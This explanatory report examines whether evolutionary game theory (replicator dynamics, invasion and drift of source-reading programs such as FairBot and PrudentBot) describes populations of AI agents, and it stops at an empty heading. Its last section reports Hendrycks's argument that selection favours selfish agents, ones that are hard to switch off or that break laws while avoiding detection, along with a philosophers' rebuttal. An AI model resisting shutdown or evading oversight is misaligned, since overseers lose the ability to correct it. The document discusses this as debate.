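# Do replicator and invasion models describe real ecosystems of deployed AI agents?

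## What are source-reading strategies and evolutionary models?

Evolutionary game theory studies how types of behaviour spread or die out in a population when the payoff to each type depends on which other types are present. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, partly to explain why animals in conflict often settle for ritual displays, and economists later used it to model learning and imitation. A separate and much smaller literature, with roots in the 1980s, covers games played by computer programs that can read one another's code before they move. Researchers have since combined the two by having a list of such programs play each other and letting those with higher payoffs become more common.

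AI agents are an obvious candidate for this kind of model because they may trade or share work with each other, and a design that does well may multiply. An AI agent is software, today usually built around a language model, that acts for a user with some independence. But agents do not multiply the way animals do. People and companies design them on purpose, developers copy the designs, buyers choose among them, and new versions replace old ones. The models can describe such a population only if their assumptions roughly hold for it.

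### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space for public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own closed and using the other's. Every worked example uses the following payoffs, which go to the player on the left.

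| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, but each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own. The players meet once, so neither can punish a defection later.

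Any payoffs in the same order make a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses 3, 2, 0 and −1. The gaps between its payoffs are different, which can matter once payoffs drive growth.

### Games between programs

In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a program instead of a move. A computer runs the programs together, and each program can read the others as files. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. A source-reading strategy is a program that takes its opponent's code as input and uses it to choose a move.

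Tennenholtz's example program compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperating if the two match exactly and defecting otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 (0 if the replacement cooperates). Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation holds in a game that is played once.

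A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by switching programs while the others keep theirs. For two players, let U₁(p₁, p₂) be player 1's payoff when programs p₁ and p₂ meet. The pair is a program equilibrium if no replacement q makes U₁(q, p₂) greater than U₁(p₁, p₂), and the same holds for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs. The definition allows a replacement to do equally well. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a stricter wording, in which any replacement must lower the payoff of the player who makes it. This report uses Tennenholtz's wording, and the difference matters when whole populations of programs compete.

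Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

Program equilibrium does not settle which outcome to expect. Two programs that always defect are also in program equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects. Tennenholtz's general theorem shows that, in any game, program equilibria can produce every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1, so mutual cooperation, mutual defection and many outcomes in between all qualify. An evolutionary model is one way of choosing among these equilibria, by working out which of them a population would reach.

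### Five programs

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Both receive the opponent's code and ignore it.

The exact-copy program just described is called CliqueBot, a name from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It never cooperates with an opponent that defects, a property Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable. But it recognizes copies only by their exact text, so adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of approved texts, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

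A program can get around this by running its opponent's program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other running the first, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* covers programs that run their opponents and argues that they are more practical than programs that rely on proofs. The best-known results come from proof-based programs, starting with FairBot.

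FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true things, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. The proof is about the opponent's behaviour, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate with each other.

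It is not obvious that two FairBots cooperate. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, which looks like an endless loop. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, some 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

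Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose S had a proof. Each FairBot, searching through proofs, would find one showing that its opponent cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, so S would be true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, and Peano Arithmetic can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof, so the searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

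Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", let B be "the second cooperates with the first", and let □X mean "X has a proof". FairBot's code implies □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first showed it in an unpublished draft.

Critch and colleagues suggest a parallel with two institutions that have inspected each other's rules. Each institution's rules make it cooperate once it knows that the other will. When they sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate, the statement is enough to make the prediction true.

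The same argument cannot prove mutual defection, because FairBot acts only on proofs that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also examined a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program looks more trusting than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other.

No real program can search for ever. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit: it checks only proofs of up to k characters. Critch and colleagues prove that two DupocBots with the same limit cooperate once k is large enough. With a small k the search can run out first, and then DupocBot defects by default. (The literature is loose about the names. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats DUPOC as the program first published under the name FairBot.)

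Barasz and colleagues see FairBot's main fault as cooperating with CooperateBot, which gives it a payoff of 3 when defecting would give it 5. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots meet both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

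In the second test, showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that a search for a proof fails, and Peano Arithmetic cannot show that about its own proofs without assuming that it is free of contradictions. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in a stronger system that includes the assumption as an axiom. This solution isn't available when proof length is limited. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to carry over to limited proofs with the right settings, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues have since built a length-limited PrudentBot and found that its behaviour towards its own copy depends on an open problem about how long certain proofs must be. If short enough proofs exist, the two copies cooperate; otherwise they defect.

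With unlimited proofs the outcomes of all pairings are known. Each entry gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

### The replicator equation

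An evolutionary model replaces the two players with a population and tracks how its make-up changes. In biology, according to the reference article *Evolutionary Games*, a strategy is an inherited trait rather than a deliberate plan, and the payoff is average reproductive success. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in their survey of the mathematics, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that high-payoff strategies may spread through learning, copying or even infection, as well as by inheritance.

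The most widely used rule for the change is the replicator equation, which dates from 1978. For a population of n types it reads

ẋᵢ = xᵢ ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx),  for i = 1, …, n.

- xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i. Shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and x is the whole list of them.
- ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes over time.
- A is the payoff table, with entry aᵢⱼ for the payoff to type i when it meets type j.
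- (Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff to type i in the current population: aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ.
- xᵀAx is the average payoff across the population: x₁(Ax)₁ + x₂(Ax)₂ + … + xₙ(Ax)ₙ.

Dividing both sides by xᵢ shows that a type's growth rate equals its payoff minus the average payoff. Only differences in payoff matter, so adding the same amount to every entry in a column of the payoff table doesn't change the growth rates.

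In a population that is half CooperateBot and half DefectBot, each bot meets either kind half the time. CooperateBot's expected payoff is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, and DefectBot's is ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3, so the population average is 2.25. CooperateBot's share therefore changes at a rate of ½ × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375, and DefectBot's share grows at 0.375. Over a time step of 0.1, CooperateBot falls from 50% to about 46%.

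The next step goes the same way. Write x for the share of CooperateBot. Its expected payoff is 3x, that of DefectBot is 5x + (1 − x) = 4x + 1, and for two types the equation simplifies to

ẋ = x(1 − x)(3x − 4x − 1) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

This is negative for every mix of the two, so CooperateBot declines until it is gone. The average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls too, from 3 when everyone cooperates towards 1 as CooperateBot disappears. The equation makes the type with the higher payoff grow, even when that lowers the average.

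Duclaux and colleagues apply this same equation to a library of source-reading programs.

### Invasion, stability and drift

Under the replicator equation, a population made up entirely of any single type does not change, because it contains no other type that could grow. So a lack of change is weak evidence that a population is stable. A better test is to add a few members of another type. If their share grows, they have invaded.

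Let E(N, R) be the payoff to a newcomer that meets a resident, and read E(R, R), E(R, N) and E(N, N) the same way. If newcomers make up a small share ε of the population, then

- a newcomer expects (1 − ε)E(N, R) + εE(N, N);
- a resident expects (1 − ε)E(R, R) + εE(R, N).

When ε is tiny, almost every meeting is with a resident, so the second terms matter only if the first terms are equal. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no small group of another type can invade once nearly everyone uses it. This requires that, for every possible newcomer, E(N, R) is no greater than E(R, R). If the two are equal, E(N, N) must be less than E(R, N), so that newcomers do worse than residents when meeting a newcomer.

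In a strict equilibrium, every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, so E(N, R) is less than E(R, R) for every newcomer and ties never arise. A strict equilibrium is therefore always evolutionarily stable. The textbook example, used in SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, is defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while the defectors get 1 from one another, so cooperation cannot get started. This argument covers newcomers that cooperate with everybody, but newcomers that read code need a separate calculation.

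A pair of CliqueBots is a strict equilibrium, because a copy of CliqueBot gets 3 against CliqueBot and any other program gets at most 1. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, since Tennenholtz's definition allows ties, but it isn't strict. A player who replaces FairBot with CooperateBot still gets 3.

A strategy that can resist a small group of newcomers may still lose to a large one. Suppose two versions of CliqueBot differ only in a comment. Each earns 3 with its own version and 1 with the other, so whichever version makes up more than half the population grows until it takes over. A new version dies out if it starts at 10% of the population but takes over if it starts at 60%. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such a threshold the invasion barrier.

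In replicator models, equilibrium only partly predicts where a population goes. A population at a strict equilibrium returns to it after a small disturbance. If a population that starts with every type present settles into a fixed mix, that mix is a Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle, because when three types beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, their shares can cycle forever.

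Shares can also change by chance when types earn the same payoff, which is called neutral drift. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, every meeting brings 3, so both types earn the average and the equation keeps their shares constant. But real populations are finite, so luck will shift the shares a little, and payoffs do nothing to reverse these shifts. Drift can matter a good deal when the tied types fare differently against a third, as FairBot and CooperateBot do against DefectBot.

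### What the models take for granted

Six assumptions go into the replicator equation and the tests for invasion.

1. There is a fixed list of types. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, and the equation has no term for anything new. Where the theory considers a newcomer, the modeller adds it by hand.
2. Copying is faithful. Each new member of type i plays exactly as the old ones do, so it has the same row in the payoff table.
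3. Growth is proportional to payoff. A type's growth rate is its payoff advantage over the average, and no other feature of the type affects it. (One particular rule for imitating others gives the same equation.)
4. Newcomers are rare and few. The stability conditions deal with one new type at a time, which starts from a tiny share.
5. The population is large and meetings are random. The chance of meeting type j equals its share xⱼ, so agents have no tendency to seek out or avoid their own kind. The population must be large enough, strictly speaking infinitely large, for luck to average out.
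6. There is no delay. The growth of each type at a given moment depends on the mix of types at that same moment.

The program games also assume that each program reads its opponent's full code before it moves, that this is the code that runs, and that every program eventually returns a move. Duclaux and colleagues call this full transparency. CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all depend on it. For example, a FairBot that cannot see its opponent's code cannot prove anything about that opponent, so it defects.

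## Which source-reading strategies resist invasion in the models?

The models support five claims about source-reading strategies. Four need only the payoff table and some algebra, and the fifth rests on a computer experiment. All five take the six modelling assumptions as given. The payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, except in the experiment, which uses its own payoffs.

### Claim 1: entry

Claim 1 is that a small group of programs that recognise each other can invade a population of defectors. Suppose a share x of the population is CliqueBot and the rest is DefectBot. A CliqueBot gets 3 when it meets a copy of itself, which happens with probability x, and 1 otherwise, so it expects 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. A DefectBot gets 1 from everyone. CliqueBot therefore earns more at any positive share, and the replicator equation becomes

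ẋ = 2x²(1 − x),

which stays positive until CliqueBot has taken over. In the terms of the stability test, a newcomer CliqueBot ties with the residents when it meets a DefectBot, and it wins the tie-break because it gets 3 from another newcomer while a DefectBot gets only 1. So defection, which is evolutionarily stable in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, stops being stable once programs can read code.

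A single copy has no advantage, though, because it meets only DefectBots and earns 1, as they do. Whether it spreads or disappears is a matter of chance. With two copies in a population of N agents, each meets the other with probability 1/(N − 1) and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2/(N − 1). In a population of 1,001, that is 1.002, a small advantage over the DefectBots' 1.

This makes CliqueBot slow to spread. If one unit of time is how long a payoff advantage of 1 takes to multiply a rare type's share by about 2.7, CliqueBot needs about 51 units to reach half the population from 1%, and about 500 from 0.1%. DefectBot invading a population of CooperateBots needs only 2.5 units from 1% and 3.7 from 0.1%, because its advantage is close to 2 from the start.

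FairBot and PrudentBot get the same payoffs as CliqueBot from their own copies and from DefectBot, so the same formula applies to them. They also cooperate with each other, so a mix of 1% FairBot and 1% PrudentBot does as well as 2% of either alone.

Small frictions can mean that a strategy needs a minimum starting share to invade, when otherwise any positive share would be enough. If reading the opponent's code lowers CliqueBot's payoff by k per meeting, its expected payoff is 1 + 2x − k, and it grows only when its share x is above k/2. With k = 0.1, it has to start above 5%. Programs that run their opponents can also need a minimum share. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the usual way to stop two such programs from running each other forever, which is for each to act without running the other with some small probability p. If a program cooperates when it acts without running its opponent,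 a DefectBot sometimes gets 5 from it, and the program grows only when its share is above p/(2 − 3p), or about 1% for p = 2%.

The evolutionary version of the argument, which Robson called the secret handshake, goes back to *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990). Robson considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some of which give everyone lower payoffs than others. A mutant carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and checks whether its opponent carries it too. Against opponents without the signal, it plays the same poor strategy as they do, so it loses nothing. With other signallers, it plays the better one. Robson found that this destroys any stable strategy with a lower payoff than another. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the gain is only temporary.

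A defector can copy the signal. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) models this with a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. Handshakers invade defectors, imitators who give the handshake and then defect invade the handshakers, and a new group with a different handshake can start the process again. As mutations become very rare, cooperation happens half the time on average. In the paper's simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods.

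Reading source code shuts out imitators. CliqueBot's signal is its entire text, and a program with the same text plays the same way, so no program can show the signal and then defect. FairBot needs no signal because it looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. Source-reading programs can therefore enter a population permanently in the model, but this depends heavily on the quality of their information. Heller and Mohlin (2015) found that when agents see only a limited amount about a partner's overall behaviour, defection is evolutionarily stable, however large that limited amount is.

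### Claim 2: defence

Claim 2 is that defectors cannot invade a population of conditional cooperators that cannot be exploited. Let y be the share of DefectBots in a population of DefectBots and FairBots. A DefectBot scores 1 against everyone, while a FairBot averages 3(1 − y) + y = 3 − 2y. FairBot's advantage is 2(1 − y), so it does better at every mix of the two, even one with 90% defectors. The advantage is close to 0 when nearly everyone defects, so FairBots spread slowly there. When defectors are rare, it is close to 2, and a 1% share of defectors falls to about 0.14% in one unit of time.

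The same argument applies to any unexploitable program R that cooperates with its copies. A newcomer could get 5 from R only by defecting while R cooperates, and R never cooperates with a defector. The most a newcomer can get is therefore 3, which requires both sides to cooperate and is what residents already get from one another. A newcomer that defects against R gets 1, so its share of the population shrinks.

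Both conditions on R matter. Critch and colleagues prove that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, whatever DupocBot's limit on proof length. But if the limit is too small for DupocBots to cooperate with each other, each bot in a population of them earns 1 per meeting, and a DefectBot that enters earns the same.

The remaining newcomers cooperate with R and score 3, the same as the residents. They can't do better by interacting with each other, because two copies of the same program can't average more than 3 (if one defects while the other cooperates, they average 2.5). So no single type can gain an advantage over R once R is established, but two types can if one creates the conditions the other needs.

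### Claim 3: erosion

Claim 3 is that unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of conditional cooperators, allowing defectors to invade. FairBot and CooperateBot tie, so in a population of the two, the share c of CooperateBots changes only by chance. An arriving DefectBot has an expected payoff of 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, which exceeds the residents' 3 once c is above one half.

Drift alone doesn't change CooperateBot's expected share. If CooperateBot starts at a share s and drifts until it either dies out or reaches one half, its expected share at the end is still s, so its chance of reaching one half is 2s. For a starting share of 5%, that chance is one in ten. If proof search lowers FairBot's payoff at all, CooperateBot can grow without drift, because it gets a slightly higher payoff than FairBot when there are no defectors.

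DefectBot can enter once c exceeds (R − P)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P is the payoff from mutual defection. The threshold here is 2/4. Lowering T raises it, so the population can include more CooperateBots before DefectBot can enter.

Once DefectBot is in, with share d alongside c CooperateBots and f FairBots, the expected payoffs are

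- CooperateBot: 3 − 3d;
- FairBot: 3 − 2d;
- DefectBot: 1 + 4c.

Let c, d and f be the population shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. FairBot earns d more than CooperateBot, so CooperateBot loses ground to FairBot as long as any defectors remain. DefectBot grows by exploiting CooperateBots, then shrinks when they become scarce. To find the whole path, let u = c/f and v = d/f. The replicator equation gives u̇ = −uvf and v̇ = 2vf(u − 1), so dv/du = −2 + 2/u. Therefore v + 2u − 2 ln u stays constant.

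Suppose drift has taken the population to 70% CooperateBot and 30% FairBot when a tiny share of DefectBots arrives. The DefectBots grow to about a third of the population and then die out, leaving roughly 24% CooperateBot and 76% FairBot. If drift had taken CooperateBot to 90%, DefectBots would reach about 89% before FairBot drove them out, and almost no CooperateBots would survive.

So erosion among these three types leads to a temporary outbreak of defection, after which drift can begin again. The population recovers only if some FairBots are left. If drift has already removed the last one, defectors take over permanently. Huttegger and Zollman argue that states that aren't evolutionarily stable can still matter a great deal to where a population goes, and a population of mostly FairBots is an example. It isn't evolutionarily stable because CooperateBot ties with it, but the payoffs bring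 it back after an outbreak.

PrudentBot resists erosion by defecting against CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. In a population of PrudentBots with a share c of CooperateBots, PrudentBot's expected payoff is 3(1 − c) + 5c = 3 + 2c and CooperateBot's is 3c. PrudentBot's advantage is 3 − c, which is never less than 2, so CooperateBot cannot spread by neutral drift.

Even a minority of PrudentBots helps a FairBot population resist CooperateBots. If a share p of the population is PrudentBot, a rare CooperateBot expects 3(1 − p) while the residents get 3. But PrudentBot and FairBot tie when no CooperateBots are present, so PrudentBot can drift out of the population, and CooperateBots can then drift in. Erosion therefore takes two rounds of drift instead of one. Any CooperateBots that appear while PrudentBots remain help counteract the first round, because PrudentBot gets 5 from each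 of them and FairBot gets only 3.

PrudentBot needs its second test, which checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that if a proof-based program of this kind looks only at how the opponent treats it, it can't establish cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

But exploiting CooperateBot can lead other programs to defect. TitForTatBot, a program that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the move it sees, so it cooperates with DupocBot but defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot's protection is also uncertain when proof length is limited. If the proofs PrudentBots need are too long, PrudentBots defect against DupocBot and each other, and a population of them earns no more than a population of DefectBots.

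### Claim 4: exclusion

Claim 4 is that programs that cooperate only with exact copies hold their ground but refuse other cooperators. A pair of CliqueBots is a strict equilibrium, so no small group of newcomers can invade. Even CooperateBot can't drift in, so there is no erosion. Of the five programs in the payoff table, CliqueBot is the only one that is evolutionarily stable against the other four. (It is also an old idea. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* traces it to McAfee in 1984.)

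But CliqueBot resists invasion by FairBot as strongly as it resists DefectBot. CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so FairBot can't prove that CliqueBot will cooperate, and it defects too. In a mix of the two, each type's expected payoff is 1 plus twice its own share of the population, so whichever starts above one half takes over. FairBot's ability to cooperate with a wider range of programs doesn't help it here, because the only other programs are CliqueBots.

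CliqueBots with different code also defect against each other, and Barasz and colleagues expected a population of them to resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". If there are m cliques of equal size and members cooperate only within their own clique, the average payoff is only 1 + 2/m, or 1.2 for ten cliques.

Under the replicator equation, the clique that starts largest wins, just as it does when there are only two cliques. A clique with a starting share of 11% beats nine rivals with 9.9% each. The winning code doesn't have to be better than the others, and the average payoff eventually reaches 3.

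A designer can't easily fix this with a more tolerant successor. Suppose version 2 cooperates with versions 1 and 2. Version 1 still defects against it because their texts differ, so version 2 gets 0 from every copy of version 1 when it could have got 1 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues note that a list of approved programs should include only those that would cooperate back. Version 2 therefore has to defect against version 1, unless the designer wrote version 2's text into version 1 from the start.

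### Claim 5: destination

Claim 5 is that payoff-driven growth ends in full cooperation from most starting mixes. The algebra so far compares two or three types at a time, so it doesn't show where a population with many types will end up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, people at first hoped that evolutionary models would solve this problem of choosing among equilibria.

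Duclaux and colleagues test this with eight programs, each of which receives its opponent's full code. A second experiment limits what the programs can see. A program earns 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The last column below, derived from the outcomes they report, gives each program's expected payoff when all eight are equally common.

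| Program | Rule | Payoff in an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | always defects | 0.75 |
| TitForTatBot | runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its move | 1.63 |
| DBot | runs the opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite move | 0.00 |
| OBot | cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1.38 |
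| EBot | defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent | 0.88 |
| DupocBot | defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate | 1.88 |
| CupodBot | cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect | 0.88 |

The proof searches are far too long to run, so the researchers instead proved how each pair would play and checked the proofs with the proof checker Lean. The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot had been an open problem. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two moves swapped throughout. Swapping the moves inside a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

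The outcomes of two other pairings, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on the open question about proof lengths. The main results assume that the proofs DupocBot needs are too long for it to find. In that case it defects against both programs while they cooperate, and gets a payoff of 3.

The equilibria of this eight-program game fall into three groups. In the first, everybody cooperates and earns 2, and in the second, everybody defects and earns 0. The third is a single mix of one half CooperateBot, one third OBot and one sixth EBot, in which both players cooperate in 11 of 18 meetings and earn 1.5 on average.

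The researchers then drew 1,000 starting mixes at random, with every possible mix equally likely, and followed each one under the replicator equation. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It survived alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs, with TitForTatBot alone in 30 and with CooperateBot alone in 7. In the other 8 it was the only program left.

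DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Suppose the population consists of CooperateBot with share c, TitForTatBot with share t, and DupocBot. A DefectBot would get 3c, so the mix is an equilibrium only if c is at most 2/3, the threshold from Claim 3 with the new payoffs. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but exploits TitForTatBot, so it would get 2c + 3t, which also must not exceed 2. Together, the two conditions imply that DupocBot's share is at least 1/9.

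The result changes somewhat with the list of programs. Removing CupodBot makes no difference. Adding two "troll" programs lowers the fraction of starting mixes that reach full cooperation to 97.5%. One of the trolls cooperates with everybody except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it and DupocBot earns 0. Adding two further proof-based programs brings the fraction back to 100%. One of these two cooperates when it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and the troll cooperates with it.

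The researchers also tried the other answer to the proof-length question, under which DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. Under that assumption, 95.9% of the starting mixes of the original eight programs reached full cooperation.

The 41 runs that failed under this other answer were still at full defection after a billion units of time. Duclaux and colleagues explain that DupocBot does invade this state, but only very slowly. By Claim 1, DupocBot's share x grows at about 2x² near full defection, so it needs roughly 1/(2x) units of time to take off. A billion units are too few if x has fallen below about one in two billion. The equation allows a share that small, but in a population of a million agents it would mean no copies at all, and the defectors would stay. So for a finite population, the 95.9% is closer to a final result than to an interim one.

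DupocBot's inclusion matters most, and it is in every version of the experiment. Without it, the remaining seven programs have no fully cooperative equilibrium. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot cooperate and earn 2 from each other, but OBot would earn 2 + t against a mix of them, where t is TitForTatBot's share, so it does better whenever any TitForTatBot is present. If the population is all CooperateBot, DefectBot would earn 3. EBot cooperates with its own copies, but TitForTatBot exploits it.

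The replicator runs include neither CliqueBot nor PrudentBot. Adding CliqueBot would create another fully cooperative end state, which DupocBot could not invade, so the outcome would depend more on which program started with the larger share. Duclaux and colleagues also use payoffs with a fairly weak temptation to defect, so a cooperative population can contain up to two thirds CooperateBot, compared with one half under the payoffs used for the other claims.

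"Most starting mixes" includes very few dominated by DefectBot. If every mix of the eight programs is equally likely, DupocBot starts with more than 1% of the population about 93% of the time. A mix with more than 90% DefectBot comes up about once in ten million draws, so a thousand draws would almost certainly include none. The experiment therefore shows where a varied population goes when it already contains a good number of conditional cooperators, but it doesn't test whether a handful of them can spread among defectors.

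## Is the spread of AI agents natural selection?

All five claims assume that a program with a higher payoff becomes more common. Whether AI agents spread this way is part of a wider dispute about whether natural selection acts on AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it does and that it will favour selfish agents. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like dog breeding. Both sides mainly want to know whether AI will become dangerous, so only some of their arguments bear on the replicator equation.

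### Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection acts on a population:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Heredity: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from. Hendrycks calls this retention.
- Differential reproduction: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions refers to genes or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three. There will be many different AI agents because companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to suit themselves. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy and modify earlier versions, and even models trained from scratch reuse known architectures and data. He adds that the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes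 over time, requires only resemblance between generations, not exact copying. Differential reproduction occurs because products that sell well attract investment and imitators.

His example from existing software is the web browser. Users left Internet Explorer for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

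Hendrycks also argues that selfish agents will tend to spread. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. If a company can easily switch off one AI system but relies on another for much of its daily work, it is more likely to keep the second, even though nobody asked for an AI that was hard to remove. Similarly, if one firm tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to do better and other firms will copy it. AI generations can also be very short, so this selection can happen many times in a short period.

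Hendrycks says only that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development", and he accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives it.

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that these are minimum conditions and that the processes meeting them can differ enormously. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each evolving population is placed along several dimensions. Wild animals and plants lie near one end of most of these dimensions. Slime molds, which have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body, are further from that end, and so are most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but don't mutate.

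Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ from typical cases of natural selection in the size of changes, transfer between lineages and direction by designers. They leave open whether it also differs in copying fidelity.

Natural selection needs accurate copying with occasional errors that supply new variants. DNA copying makes roughly one error per 100,000 nucleotides, but proofreading and repair reduce the rate in organisms like humans to at most about one per ten billion base pairs per generation. Computers also copy files very accurately. But Boudry and Friederich find it unclear whether new AI variants will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers, and Hendrycks doesn't settle the question.

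**Size of changes.** Organisms mostly change in small genetic steps. Engineers can replace a whole system with one that they designed from scratch.

Offspring usually inherit only from their parents, so lines of descent form a branching tree. AI companies borrow from each other, especially where code is open, which tangles the branches. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as this borrowing increases, although bacteria also swap genes a good deal.

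**Direction by intelligent designers.** They consider this dimension the most important. Designers can choose which variants to create, and people can choose which variants spread. They think the second choice matters more, because even random variation ends up serving whoever does the selecting. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions whether its variants arise by accident or by design, and whether or not anyone is choosing among them.

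Boudry and Friederich's main charge, which follows from this last point, is that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI and a narrower one, blind selection, to predict the result. He sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because, he says, it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the conditions hold. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, such as lions that kill the cubs of rival males, and nobody chose which lions would breed.

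### Domestication

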